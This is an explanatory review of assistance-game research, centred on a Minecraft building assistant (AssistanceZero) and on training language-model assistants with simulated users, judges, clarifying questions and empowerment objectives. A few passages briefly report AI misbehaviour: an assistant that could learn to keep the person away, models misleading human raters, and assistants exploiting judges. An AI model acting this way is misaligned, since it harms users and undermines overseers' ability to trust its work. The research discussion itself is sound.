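The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. A placement specifies both a cell and a block type. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible actions at more than 20,000, of which placing and breaking make up about 12,100. The rest are probably for giving blocks to the other player, which matters only in a version of the game where blocks are scarce. Players can reach only nearby cells, so few actions are valid at any moment.

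Here θ is the blueprint of a house, which the person sees as a transparent overlay on the world and the assistant can't see. In *CraftAssist*, Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers 30 minutes to build any house they liked, and released recordings of 2,586 houses. Laidlaw and colleagues drew their goals from this dataset and shrank the larger houses to fit within 9 × 8 × 8 cells. The assistant therefore trained on fewer than 2,586 of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints.

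The reward at each step is the fall in edit distance d, the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current state s into the blueprint:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the next state. The published formula has the two terms the wrong way round, but the text explains that a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel out, and the total reward is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A finished house would then earn the same reward whether or not the assistant helped. Help increases the total reward because the discount factor is 0.95, so a block placed 20 steps later is worth 0.36 instead of 1. The reward also does not depend on who corrects a mistake. If the assistant places a wrong block and the person breaks it on the next step, the team loses 1 and gains 0.95, even though the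 person had to fix the mistake.

### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

Once the designer has fixed the person's policy, the game becomes an assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free method, meaning that it doesn't learn to predict what will happen next. PPO plays many episodes and adjusts a network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The network had a memory (an LSTM), so in principle it could carry a belief about the house between steps. The assistant's partner was a second network trained to imitate human builders.

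The table gives averages over 1,000 test episodes with houses the assistants had not seen in training. It includes AssistanceZero, the method Laidlaw and colleagues developed after PPO failed.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Person's placements and breakages | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
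| The same, paid only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO easily built a house when it could see the blueprint, so the difficulty came from the hidden goal. Suppose an assistant is right with probability p whenever it places a block. The placement has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above ½. An untrained network is nearly always wrong, so early in training it mostly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses reward, and the policy settles on building little or nothing. To do better, it would have to learn simultaneously to predict the house and to act on the prediction, using a reward that also depends on the person's actions, which it controls only indirectly.

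This explanation is the researchers' hypothesis, but one of their 21 further PPO variants supports it. In that variant, the network also had to predict the blueprint, and the best assistant's share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Training a network to predict the goal seems to help little if the algorithm doesn't use the prediction for planning.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the noise that comes from the person's actions. Without this change, the PPO assistants wandered about or placed and broke the same block over and over. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. If the person is about to place ten correct blocks, the shared reward counts those blocks for the assistant too. An assistant rewarded only for its own actions gets nothing from them, so it could do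 better by keeping the person away and placing the blocks itself.

### Planning with predicted goals and predicted actions

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation. In chess, the rules determine the position after each move and who has won. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore needs a network that predicts both. The network reads the history of states and actions and has four outputs, called heads:

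- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the discounted reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each cell, the probability of each block type in the person's blueprint.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the person could take next.

The goal head serves as the assistant's belief. It needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers because it treats each cell separately, so it can't represent a belief that the walls are either all stone or all wood. This doesn't affect the expected reward of the next action, which depends only on the cell where the action takes place. Once the person places a wooden block, the network recalculates every cell and can predict wood for the whole wall.

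Before each action, the assistant runs a number of simulations, and each one extends a tree of possible futures:

1. From the current history h, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of trying a so far, π is the policy head's probability, N(h) counts all the tries from h, and N(h, a) counts the tries of a. The second term favours actions that the network considers promising but that the search has rarely tried.
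2. The search draws an action for the person from the human-action head and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. It then adds that history and runs the network on it.
5. It passes the rewards and the new value estimate back along the path and updates each Q.

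The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. AssistanceZero averages over possible goals at every step, whereas POMCP, the tree search used for small cooking games, draws one possible goal for each simulation.

Suppose the goal head gives a 70% chance that a certain empty cell should be stone. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the person's next action is certain to show whether stone is right, waiting one step and placing the block only if it is right is worth 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The search can account for this benefit of waiting because the simulated person's action changes the history, and the goal head then gives new probabilities. But placing the block at once and breaking it on the next step if it was wrong is worth slightly more, 0.7 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.95) = 0.685, because a wrong guess loses only 0.05 when it is corrected that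 quickly.

To estimate rewards during search, AssistanceZero scores the person's simulated action using the goal probabilities after that action, because a person who places a block in an unexpected spot probably wants it there. It scores the assistant's own action using the probabilities from before the step, because the assistant's choice contains no new evidence about θ. Using the later probabilities for both would give the same average but add noise, because the person's simulated action differs from one simulation to the next.

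### Training the network

During training, the simulator knows the blueprint and the person's actions, so it can supply correct answers for both prediction heads. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, averages the sum of five terms over all the time steps:

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the policy head from the search's choices | Teaches the network to choose as the search would | 1 |
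| Squared error of the value head | Matches the estimate to the discounted reward that followed | 0.01 |
| −log of the probability given to the true blueprint | Teaches the goal head to infer the house | 3 |
| Divergence of the goal head from its own earlier predictions | Stops it from fitting only the latest houses | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| −log of the probability given to the person's actual action | Teaches the human-action head | 1 |

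The third term lets the assistant form a belief without ever applying Bayes' rule. If training draws blueprints from the prior and the person's actions from the human model, the predictions that minimise this term on average are the correct posterior probabilities for each cell. The network learns to approximate these probabilities, so any errors in the prior or the human model carry over to its predictions.

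AssistanceZero's training loop repeats three stages. First, it plays 64 steps in each of 256 copies of the game, running 100 search simulations before every assistant action. Second, it adds these steps to a buffer that holds the latest 262,144. Third, it draws 65,536 steps from the buffer and updates the network on them. Five hundred rounds produce about 8.2 million steps of play. This is feasible because Laidlaw and colleagues wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

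They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without memory, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2% to −0.6%, so it undid slightly more correct work than it added. Without the fourth term of the loss, the share fell to 18.1%, but this drop is less certain because each figure has an error margin of about five points.

With the imitation-based partner, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house by nine percentage points. Switching off search at test time made no difference, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computing while the assistant is helping. AssistanceZero did use more computing in training. According to the published settings, the PPO assistants trained for about 4.9 million steps without search. Longer training might not have helped them, since they had already converged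 on doing little.

AssistanceZero can respond in real time because it does most of its computation beforehand. A GeForce 1080 Ti, an old consumer graphics card, can run about 20 simulations per action at Minecraft's normal speed, and the policy head needs no simulations. But the method is approximate and doesn't guarantee that the assistant is close to the best response.

PPO can still work when the designer separates prediction from action in another way. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach for drone racing that shares control with a learner of unknown skill. In simulation, the coach's policy was trained with the learner's skill level as an input. With real learners, the coach used an estimate based on how they flew. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach reduced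 lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. The coach's reward depends on how well the learner will fly alone, while the learner wants to fly well now, so this isn't an assistance game. An assistant trained this way would also never learn to wait for evidence about θ or look for it, because its policy always receives θ during training.

### Eight models of the person

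All of this training needs a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two players could watch each other's actions but not talk.

The researchers built eight models. Two were planners trained with PPO and AlphaZero, without human data, to build houses efficiently. Three were clones, networks trained to predict the actions recorded in solo sessions, sessions with a helper, or both. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search on top of each clone.

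*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL because networks that imitate strong players tend to play worse than the players they imitate. Its search for chess and Go uses the same selection rule as AssistanceZero's, but π is the move probabilities of the imitation network, or clone. The constant c controls how human-like the play is. With a very large c the search follows the clone, and with c near zero it is guided mainly by reward. In between, it approximately maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. In chess, a clone of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding search with c = 2 raised this to 54.3%, but with c = 0.5 it fell to 52.4%.

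Laidlaw and colleagues compared their eight models on how well they predicted real actions and how fast they built. The measure of prediction is cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower is better:

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
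|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO planner | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero planner | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, sessions alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, sessions with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, sessions alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, sessions with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
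| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. Guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO planner predicted people worse than random guessing. It gave high probabilities to efficient actions that people didn't take. The clones predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors led them into situations that the recordings didn't cover, where they made more errors.

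In Minecraft, unlike in chess, adding search made the predictions slightly worse, but it brought the building speed close to that of real people. The choice of c traded building speed against prediction accuracy. At c = 10, the model had built 82% of the house after ten minutes, but its cross-entropy for people building alone was 2.28. At c = 50, it had built 65%, and its cross-entropy was 1.91. Laidlaw and colleagues chose c = 30 as a compromise.

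These models depart from the theory in two ways. First, the formal game assumes that a person acts only on the current state and θ, but the clones predicted people better when they could also remember earlier steps. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a model with memory can represent builders of different skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had represented skill more directly, by varying how closely piKL follows the clone, and then trained a partner for the resulting range of players. Second, piKL's search in Minecraft plans as if the other player will do nothing, so the model person doesn't plan to teach, and any teaching in its behaviour has to come from the recordings.

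The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, for 100 episodes per pair. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, judged by how much of the house the pair completed and how few actions the person needed, and the planners produced the worst. An assistant trained with a perfectly efficient builder is badly prepared to work with anyone else, which agrees with what Chan and colleagues found for simulated learners in bandit problems. Although the clones made better predictions, they were not better training partners than piKL. However, three of the eight test partners were piKL models, which may have favoured assistants trained with piKL.

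A ranking of assistants can be more reliable than the scores it is based on. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested all 16 pairings of four AI models, with each model playing both the assistant and the person. An assistant's score depended on which model played the person, but the ranking stayed fairly stable, with Fable 5.1 always first and GPT-5.6 last.

### Building with real people

For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with piKL on all the sessions. They also built two assistants by imitation. The first, roughly equivalent to code autocomplete, learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed. They made the second by training the first further on the recordings of the experienced helper, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before RLHF in training a language model.

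Neither imitation-based assistant helped the piKL simulated person much. The simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the SFT assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The SFT assistant built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. The SFT assistant learned from only nine recordings of a single helper, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of them. AssistanceZero trained on millions of simulated steps, with a reward function that had access to every blueprint. The result shows how much an accurate simulator can help when human examples are scarce, but it is weaker evidence of how SFT would do with plenty of them.

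In the human study, sixteen people each built one house from the test set five times. They first built it alone for practice, then alone again, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. People get faster as they repeat a house, so the researchers balanced the order of these last four conditions across participants. The participants didn't know which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed. None of the helpers had seen the houses before, and the expert was not one of the researchers.

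Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). This measure includes the work of breaking blocks the assistant placed wrongly, but leaves out time and movement. The difference in ratings between AssistanceZero and the SFT assistant is large enough to be convincing even with 16 participants. The study did not test assistants trained with the other human models, so the evidence for piKL as a training partner still comes from simulation.

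Some of the most useful behaviour involved corrections. In one case, Laidlaw and colleagues show the assistant building the walls one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps to break the rest. The network had learned from simulated sessions that a broken block at the top of a wall is evidence about the whole row, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' scheme a designer has to specify what a correction means. In other sessions, the assistant dug out a foundation after the person had marked its outline, and carried on with a roof while the person worked elsewhere.

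### What the experiments leave open

The study has no full RLHF baseline, so it can't show that assistance games do better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons for leaving it out. RLHF usually treats the problem as having one agent, while this game has two. For language models, RLHF also usually compares single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements, and it is hard to judge whether one step left is more helpful than one step up. Comparing short clips, as Christiano and colleagues did with simulated robots, might have avoided the second problem. The researchers add that SFT alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but SFT barely worked in this game, so that is weak evidence about how RLHF would have performed here.

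Another limit is that the test houses, though new to the assistant, came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the results don't show how it would act with someone who wanted to build a ship. Training also required the true blueprint for every simulated session. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) similarly objects that robots that infer goals in order to help need the full set of possible goals and a record of the goal behind each past action. In a home, this would require a lot of labelling or questions to the user. Predicting the person's next action directly avoids the labels but loses the structure that goals give to behaviour. The autocomplete assistant in Minecraft used this approach and built 2.3% of the house.

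Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero design and retrains on recordings of its user's play. Retraining might help it with goals missing from the original dataset, but Gensyn reports no results.

### Learning to infer goals without labels

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, removed the need for labelled goals. They trained a language model to watch someone act and to propose several goals gᵢ, each with a probability qᵢ. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model by the formula

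Σ qᵢ · log(P(actions | gᵢ) · P(gᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ.

The first sum is high when the proposed goals are plausible and explain what the person did. The second part rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals. Suppose two goals have values of 0.3 and 0.1 for P(actions | g) · P(g). Putting all the probability on the first gives a reward of log 0.3 = −1.20. Splitting it 0.75 to 0.25, as Bayes' rule would, gives log 0.4 = −0.92, the highest possible reward for these two goals. The model can therefore learn to maintain a belief without being told the true goal. The method still needs a human model, either a planner or another language model, to estimate how likely the actions are under each goal.

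In simulated household tasks such as setting a table, a small model trained this way (Qwen3-4B) let the person finish 19.1% faster than alone, compared with 2.3% before training. The gain fell to 5.2% without the reward for spreading probability and to 10.3% with only one proposed goal. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model with 12 people. The untrained model sped them up by 2.6%, the trained one by 19.7%, and Google's general-purpose Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%. The difference between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant.

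General-purpose models did much worse in a simpler grid world, where GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speed-up. Their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The small trained models gave speed-ups of 23% and 24.5% there. This suggests that an assistant needs a belief about the goal that changes steadily with the evidence, which a generally strong model may not have.

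MindZero passes its list of goals to a separate planner, so it is closer to the two-module design than to an assistance game. In its basic formula, the planner weights the actions that suit each goal by that goal's probability, without accounting for how much an action would reveal about the person. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with AssistanceZero, and the two sets of results come from different tasks with different measures.

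A more radical alternative leaves out goals altogether. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions influence what happens. Clearing a blocked doorway, for example, helps someone whichever room they want to reach. The method outperformed earlier empowerment methods on synthetic benchmarks and scaled to the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants, which beat the tested alternatives when working with simulated programmers. An assistant of this kind can't be wrong about θ, because it doesn't estimate θ. But nothing in its objective favors one roof over another, so it would struggle to finish the one that the person had started.

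## Applying the method to language-model assistants

A conversation can also be an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a plan for training language models this way, though they ran no experiment on it. The person and the assistant take turns sending messages until the person ends the chat. The rest of the game translates as follows:

| Part of the game | In a conversation |
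|---|---|
| State | All the messages so far |
| Action | The next message |
| θ | A written description of a task, or a set of tests that the finished code must pass |
| Prior over Θ | A large collection of such tasks |
| Human model | A language model with instructions to act as someone who has that task, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats |
| Reward | A second language model's verdict on whether the chat completed the task, or the test results |

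The simulated user and the judge see θ, but the assistant sees only the messages. If a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages, the assistant has a reason to ask about it. The assistant also gains nothing by convincing the user that bad work is good, because the judge checks the work against the task.

In the coding version, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest hiding some of the tests from the simulated user too. The assistant then earns more reward by fixing bugs that the user would never have noticed. This departs from the formal game, in which the person knows θ completely, and the coordinator proof depends on that knowledge. Training is still possible because the simulated user's fixed policy makes the assistant's problem an ordinary POMDP.

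### Why the assistant gains by asking

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a dialogue. A user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One assistant writes it immediately and adds steps the user never mentioned, such as removing punctuation and common words like "the". The user objects to some of this, but the final version still fails the tests. The other assistant first asks which word-splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors, and its code passes every test.

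In a simpler version, suppose the user may or may not want to keep punctuation, and may or may not want to keep common words, with all four combinations equally likely. Code that does what the user wants gives a reward of 1. Answering a question about both choices reduces the reward by 0.1. If the assistant writes the wrong function, the user can read it, find the fault and explain it, which reduces the reward by 0.3, and the assistant then gets it right. If the user misses the fault, the reward is 0.

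| The assistant's first reply | User notices every fault | User notices half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | 0.775 | 0.51 |
| Asks, then writes the code | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Asking is better here because correcting a mistake greatly reduces the reward. If a correction reduced it by only 0.1 and the user noticed every fault, writing the code immediately would have an expected reward of 0.925, and the assistant should guess. A Minecraft assistant faces the same choice when it can place a block now and break it a step later.

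In an example from Wu and colleagues, one assistant first replies with a complete function and the other with a question. They scored these replies using several rewards. When only the first reply counted, a judge of helpfulness preferred the function, and both replies scored zero on a code test because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the function when the reward also counted the turns that followed.

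### What standard RLHF leaves out

RLHF for chatbots usually has raters compare single replies, so it doesn't reward a model for asking a question that leads to a better answer later. It also does little to train the model to consider several possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues add that a model can learn to mislead its human raters. The restriction to single replies came from how developers applied RLHF to chatbots, since Christiano and colleagues' experiments used clips that covered many actions.

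Assistance games and language-model assistants came from different research programmes. In the mid-2010s, some researchers hoped to infer human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the inferred reward. They proposed assistance games to fix some of the flaws in this plan. The most impressive AI systems of the time were reinforcement learners such as AlphaGo, which had no way to predict what people want. Language models later learned a great deal about human preferences from text, before interacting with any user.

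By 2022, RLHF had become the default instead of assistance games. In RLHF, no person acted alongside the AI, and the AI kept no explicit belief about what people wanted. RLHF was cruder, but it worked on large models, while exact solvers for assistance games could handle only small problems. Laidlaw and colleagues write that researchers largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because planning under uncertainty about the reward seemed intractable and assistance games need an accurate model of the human.

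Much current research trains assistants on whole conversations, so the criticism that RLHF ignores later turns no longer applies to it. Wu and colleagues cite several 2024 studies that extended RLHF in this way. In *MIMESIS* (2026), an assistant learns from complete conversations with a simulated user through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several conversations for the same task and reinforces the replies in those that score above the group's average. If the assistant can't see the user's goal, this kind of training also rewards it for working the goal out, even though it never calculates a belief about what it is. Both criticisms still apply to any model trained one reply at a time.

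### Training on simulated conversations

CollabLLM comes close to what Laidlaw and colleagues propose. To score a possible reply, it simulates how the conversation might continue with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a goal g. The score is the average, over these continuations, of

R* = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating of the interaction.

The task score compares the result with a reference solution for g. Length is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily length counts. Simulating whole conversations for every reply would take a lot of computation, so the method simulates only a few turns ahead. Two turns gave a good balance between results and computation.

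Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to prefer replies with high scores. They compared one version of the result, trained with a method called online DPO, with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions:

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
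| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document writing, rated by a model | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's main reported result is an 18.5% relative gain in task performance over the prompted model. In coding, the gain is two percentage points. Interactivity rose much more, but training directly rewarded it.

Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a document with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model, and their satisfaction was 17.6% higher. The prompted model took the longest, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

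CollabLLM also sometimes asks for clarification when a question is already clear. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it did so for 28% of the clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. It also asked about more of the ambiguous ones, 53% compared with 15%.

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply deserved the credit. CollabLLM addresses this by simulating what follows each reply. *MIMESIS* turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulated user to rate every turn from its own point of view. These methods make the assistant depend even more on how realistic the simulated user is.

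### How realistic the simulated user is

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulated user matters. They trained copies of a small assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One was a language model instructed to role-play. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to OpenAI's chatbots. Both knew the user's intent, which the assistant couldn't see.

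In the final study, 283 people compared pairs of assistants side by side on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-player.

This problem did not show in the training scores. The assistant trained with the role-player had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 with that partner. It scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulated user it wasn't trained with can therefore reveal some of the problem before a human study. Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned user produced a better one.

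*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) suggests that language models write cooperative, well-organised messages when they play users because developers train them to be good assistants. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a customer-service test that normally has a simulated customer, to compare simulators with people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's.

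Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely lost patience. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

Fine-tuned simulators did badly on this index. UserLM-8b, which also learned from real chats, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The tasks differed from those in Suh and colleagues' study, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the results. A τ-bench customer has to keep to a detailed list of facts and conditions, and Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned models followed such instructions poorly. The users in Suh and colleagues' study had only a broad intent, such as writing a blog post about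 learning a language. Real chats seem to be good training data for simulating a user in open-ended conversation, but a simulated user with a complicated task must also remember the details of that task.

Making simulated users less helpful isn't enough either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) removed information from users' messages during training, but the resulting agents were no better at helping users who leave things out than agents trained on complete messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators missed much of the variety in how people behave when coding and writing. It took a first step towards closing this gap by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviors.

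### How reliable the judge is

A judge that knows the task removes one reason for the assistant to deceive the user, but the assistant can still learn to exploit the judge. Suh and colleagues guarded against this by using different judges for training and automatic tests.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of the people who had taken part in the conversations. The model's ratings were too high for how human-like the agent seemed and how willing people would be to use it again, and slightly too low for whether the agent had completed the task. Training an assistant on such ratings would do little to correct the behavior that annoys people.

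Automatic tests have a different weakness. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partly successful. As customers, the participants couldn't see the database, so they may have missed some real errors. In other cases, the agent may have found a valid solution that the test didn't allow, and audits have found mistakes in the benchmark. The test also doesn't distinguish a failed task from a correct refusal of something the company's policy forbids. If the test results are the reward, θ includes only what the tests check.

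### Learning when to ask

Leading models seldom ask for clarification when a request is vague. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user supplied a missing detail only if the model asked about it.

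The table shows how often models asked a question first. It also shows how well their final answers to vague requests matched what the user wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Asks when the request is vague | Asks when it is complete | Match with what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | – | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | – | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | – | 0.54 |
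| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| The same, prompted to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| The same, trained to ask | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

The prompt made the model ask almost as often when nothing was missing. Training taught it to tell the two cases apart.

To train the model, the researchers had another language model write several possible questions for each stage of a conversation. They rewarded each question for the number of missing details it brought out and for the quality of the final answers it led to, less a penalty for every extra turn. The reward for missing details resembles information gain, and the reward for answer quality is closer to the value of information. The reward for answer quality mattered more. Leaving it out lowered the match from 0.67 to 0.60, while leaving out the reward for missing details lowered it only to 0.66.

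This test counts asking a question as correct whenever the researchers had removed information, even if a sensible guess would have served the user just as well. The simulated user also answers every relevant question without complaint. The gain was smaller on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, where the trained model asked about only 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%.

Other projects differ mainly in how they score a question. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge records which items on a list of missing information the questions covered. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to ask about software tasks. Its scoring includes a redundancy check, in which a language model tries to answer the question from the information already available. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains the assistant with a single fixed user, simulated by GPT-4o, that knows the true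 intent, so the assistant could learn habits that suit only that user.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model ask too few questions. In one training run in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.881, so anyone watching only the reward could have missed the change.

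### Keeping the person's options open

Questions interrupt people, and simulated users and judges are unreliable. Empowerment methods avoid both. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains the assistant to maximise

expected Σ γᵗ · I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s).

I is mutual information, the number of bits that the person's action aᴴ reveals about a later state s⁺. Suppose someone is equally likely to head for either of two doors. If boxes block both doors, the person stays in the same room whichever they choose, and the information is 0 bits. Once the assistant moves the boxes, each door leads to a different room, and the information is 1 bit.

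An earlier method, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied. The 2024 method trains neural networks to predict later states, with and without knowledge of the person's action, and rewards the assistant according to the difference. The table gives the scores in three kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked, where a simulated person worked with different assistants:

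| Kitchen | 2024 method | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The 2024 method clearly improved on the 2020 one. The comparison with reward inference is less informative, because the reward-inference assistant barely beat random moves in the first kitchen, did no better than random in the second and did much worse in the third.

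An action can't reveal more information than it contains, so a completely predictable action contributes no empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses this fact to build a coding assistant that types the predictable parts of a program and leaves the decisions to the programmer. From a random point in each existing program in the training data, the assistant learns to write the longest continuation of the program's own text that a language model gives a total probability above 2^(−η).

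For example, suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6. The probability of the continuation is 0.95 after one token, 0.90 after two, 0.86 after three and 0.51 after four. With η = 0.32 the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and let the programmer choose the fourth.

Eighteen people tried this assistant on programming problems and compared it with the untrained model, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers set η to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made shorter suggestions and fewer of them, about 208 per person compared with 333. The study can't separate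 the effect of empowerment from that of interrupting less, so any assistant that stops when it is unsure might have done as well.

The main objection to maximising people's options is that they often want fewer. The 2024 paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would have tried to stop them. Someone who asks an assistant to delete an old account also wants to give up an option. The paper proves that empowerment supports the person's average reward over the long run, but only if their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen.

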